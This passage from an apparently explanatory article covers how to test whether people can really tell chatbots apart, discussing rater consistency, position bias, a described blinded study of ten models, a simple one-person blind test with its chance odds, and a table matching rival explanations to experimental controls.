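The repeated pairs measure how consistent raters are, and even experts can be quite inconsistent. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed tests of 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 per cent of the judges scored all three samples within the same medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

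Inconsistent raters can still be useful, but the study needs more of them. Suppose raters give the same verdict on 75 per cent of the repeated pairs, where guessing would give 50. One explanation is that they have a settled opinion about each pair and report it correctly about 85 per cent of the time. If those opinions favoured A by 60 to 40, the votes would split about 57 to 43, and the researcher would need about 390 independent votes, instead of the 195 needed if raters always reported their opinions correctly.

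Text is easier to recognise than wine, so raters may remember their earlier answers and seem more consistent than they are. Placing the repeats near the end of the session reduces this problem. If raters contradict themselves mostly when the replies swap positions, order is probably the cause. Liu and colleagues found that AI judges with a strong preference for one position can look insensitive to quality when an analysis leaves out the order term. The same could happen with human raters, so a researcher should check for a position preference before excluding someone as careless.

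### A study of ten models

Researchers have run studies with many of these features. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, 47 volunteers each judged ten models' answers to 62 questions between December 2025 and February 2026, producing 29,140 ratings. They rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each answer reproduced the content of a reference answer written by experts.

The raters worked in spreadsheets that hid the models' names. The researchers set the order using a balanced Latin square, a larger design related to the Williams square for four models. With 47 raters and ten orders, seven orders would have had five raters and three would have had four, an imbalance too small to matter much. The researchers limited raters to 60 answers a session to reduce fatigue.

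The analysis treated both the questions and the raters as random samples. Differences between models accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in ratings, questions for 14 per cent and raters for 9 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent includes chance differences between a model's answers. Each person collected and rated a separate set of answers, so the study can't distinguish these differences from the effects of a rater's passing moods.

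The researchers also tested whether models were equivalent, having decided that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would be too small to matter. Eight of the ten models had very similar results, and all 28 pairs among them passed the test. With a stricter limit of 3 points, 24 pairs passed. This is much better evidence of similarity than a failure to find a significant difference.

The blinding was weaker than the rest of the design. The raters had collected the answers themselves, and the researchers removed only the information that identified the source, so raters could still recognise a model from its formatting and stock phrases. The published procedure does not mention asking raters to guess which model they were reading. Since the raters were experienced chatbot users, some may well have identified a few models.

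The study also scored answers against a reference rather than measuring personality, so a warm, candid and correct answer could get a low score for making different points. Before starting, raters discussed practice answers as a group and had to agree with experts on at least 80 per cent of them. This training suits comparisons with a reference, but it would be a mistake in a study of warmth, where the researcher wants people's ordinary impressions. The work also took each person about 60 unpaid hours, so few studies could copy the design in full.

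### A test for one person

A user who only wants to know whether they can tell two chatbots apart can test this with a friend's help and without a statistical model. The user writes 20 new prompts of the kind they normally send. The friend puts each one to both chatbots in new conversations with memory switched off, and copies the replies into a document without the chatbots' names. For each prompt, the friend tosses a coin to decide which reply goes first. The user reads all 20 pairs and writes down which reply they think came from which chatbot, and the friend reveals the answers only at the end.

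Someone guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 trials right about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high is therefore good evidence that the user can tell the two models apart, at least on their own prompts. A lower score is much less informative, because a user with a moderate ability to tell them apart could easily score below 15.

| How often the user would be right in the long run | Chance of scoring 15 or more out of 20 |
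|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

The prompts have to be new because the user might remember replies to old ones. They should also differ from one another, or one distinctive habit could determine the result of every trial. The user must settle on 20 trials beforehand and count only the first attempt, because anyone who takes the test five times and keeps the best score has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching 15 out of 20 by guessing.

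A high score doesn't show which features the user recognised. They may think they recognised warmth when they actually recognised bullet points. To test the claim about warmth, they can pick the warmer reply in each pair without trying to guess its source. If they predicted that A would be warmer, the probability of picking A's reply 15 or more times by chance is again about 2 per cent. Bullet points may still influence their choices if they recognise A by them and expect it to be warm, so it helps if the friend also converts the replies to plain text.

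Even then, the result applies to one person, one set of prompts and the versions available that week. It doesn't show that other people would agree, or that the warmer chatbot is more honest. That may not matter if the user is only choosing which chatbot to use, but they would need something closer to the study with 120 raters before telling everyone else that A is warmer.

### Which control tests which explanation

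| Rival explanation for "A is warmer than B" | Control that tests it | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The brand name makes A seem warmer | Hide the names from one group and show them to another | A's lead is much larger when raters see the names |
| Raters recognise A by its style | Ask raters to guess the source and explain why | They often identify A, and by clues other than its warmth |
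| Raters favour a position | Balance the order and include an order term | The result depends mostly on which reply comes first |
| People gave A different prompts | Send both models identical prompts | A's lead disappears |
| The chosen prompts happened to suit A | Draw many prompts at random and treat them as a sample | The margin of error grows to include no difference |
| A produced a few lucky replies | Sample each model several times per prompt | A's lead disappears with new replies |
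| People report differences whether or not the models differ | Include placebo pairs | Raters report as many differences in placebo pairs, and real pairs show no lean towards A |
| A few raters with strong tastes decided the result | Use many raters and include a rater effect | The margin of error grows to include no difference |
| Raters are answering almost at random | Repeat some pairs | Raters contradict themselves about half the time |
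| The user's standards have changed since an update | Have people judge old, frozen replies again | The old replies get different ratings from before |
| The product settings differ, and the models don't | Compare the models through the API as well as the app | A leads only in the app |
| Raters mistake tone for candour, if the claim is about candour | Use prompts with known answers | The model that sounds more candid misses more errors |
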